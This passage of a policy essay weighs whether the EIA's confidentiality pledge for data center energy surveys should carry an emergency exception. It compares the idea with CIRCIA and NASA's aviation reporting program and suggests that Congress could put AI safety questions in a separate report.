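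An exception that is both narrow and useful is also difficult to write. If it covered only a specific threat to someone's life, companies would have little to fear, but it wouldn't cover the missing cluster, because a large unregistered computer isn't in itself such a threat. CIRCIA's wording also includes "a specific threat of serious economic harm". A determined lawyer could probably fit an unregistered AI cluster into that, and soon many other things, so the exception would become a way to enforce the registration law.

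The aviation program has kept its exceptions for fifty years without driving pilots away. But an airplane crash is public, so pilots give up little secrecy by agreeing that NASA may report one. A data center company that agreed to similar exceptions would give up secrecy about facts that perhaps nobody else knows.

The benefit of an emergency exception would be small for the EIA's survey. Returns about last year's electricity use and cooling equipment will rarely reveal a danger that someone can still prevent. Answers to questions about safety tests or stolen models, which the Commerce Department proposed to ask in 2024, are much more likely to reveal one. The government could put those questions in a separate report under rules like CIRCIA's, and companies would know that officials might act on their answers. A company willing to disclose a danger in a statistical return with an emergency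 exception would probably disclose it in the separate report too.

A separate report would still miss dangers that a statistician has noticed but the company hasn't. For example, a statistician who sees every company's figures might recognize that the same equipment is failing at many sites, but she could usually warn the industry without identifying anyone. An exception would mainly help when one site has a danger that its operator has overlooked, that appears in an energy survey, and that is still preventable when the survey arrives. Such a case is possible but seems too rare to justify weakening the pledge to all 1,400 respondents.

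If Congress disagreed, it would have to change the law, because the EIA couldn't add an emergency exception to its pledge and still keep CIPSEA's protection. Congress could limit the damage by applying the exception only to future returns and barring the use of a disclosed return as evidence against the company that filed it. It could also require the EIA to publish the number of disclosures each year, so that companies could see how often officials used the exception before filling in the next form.
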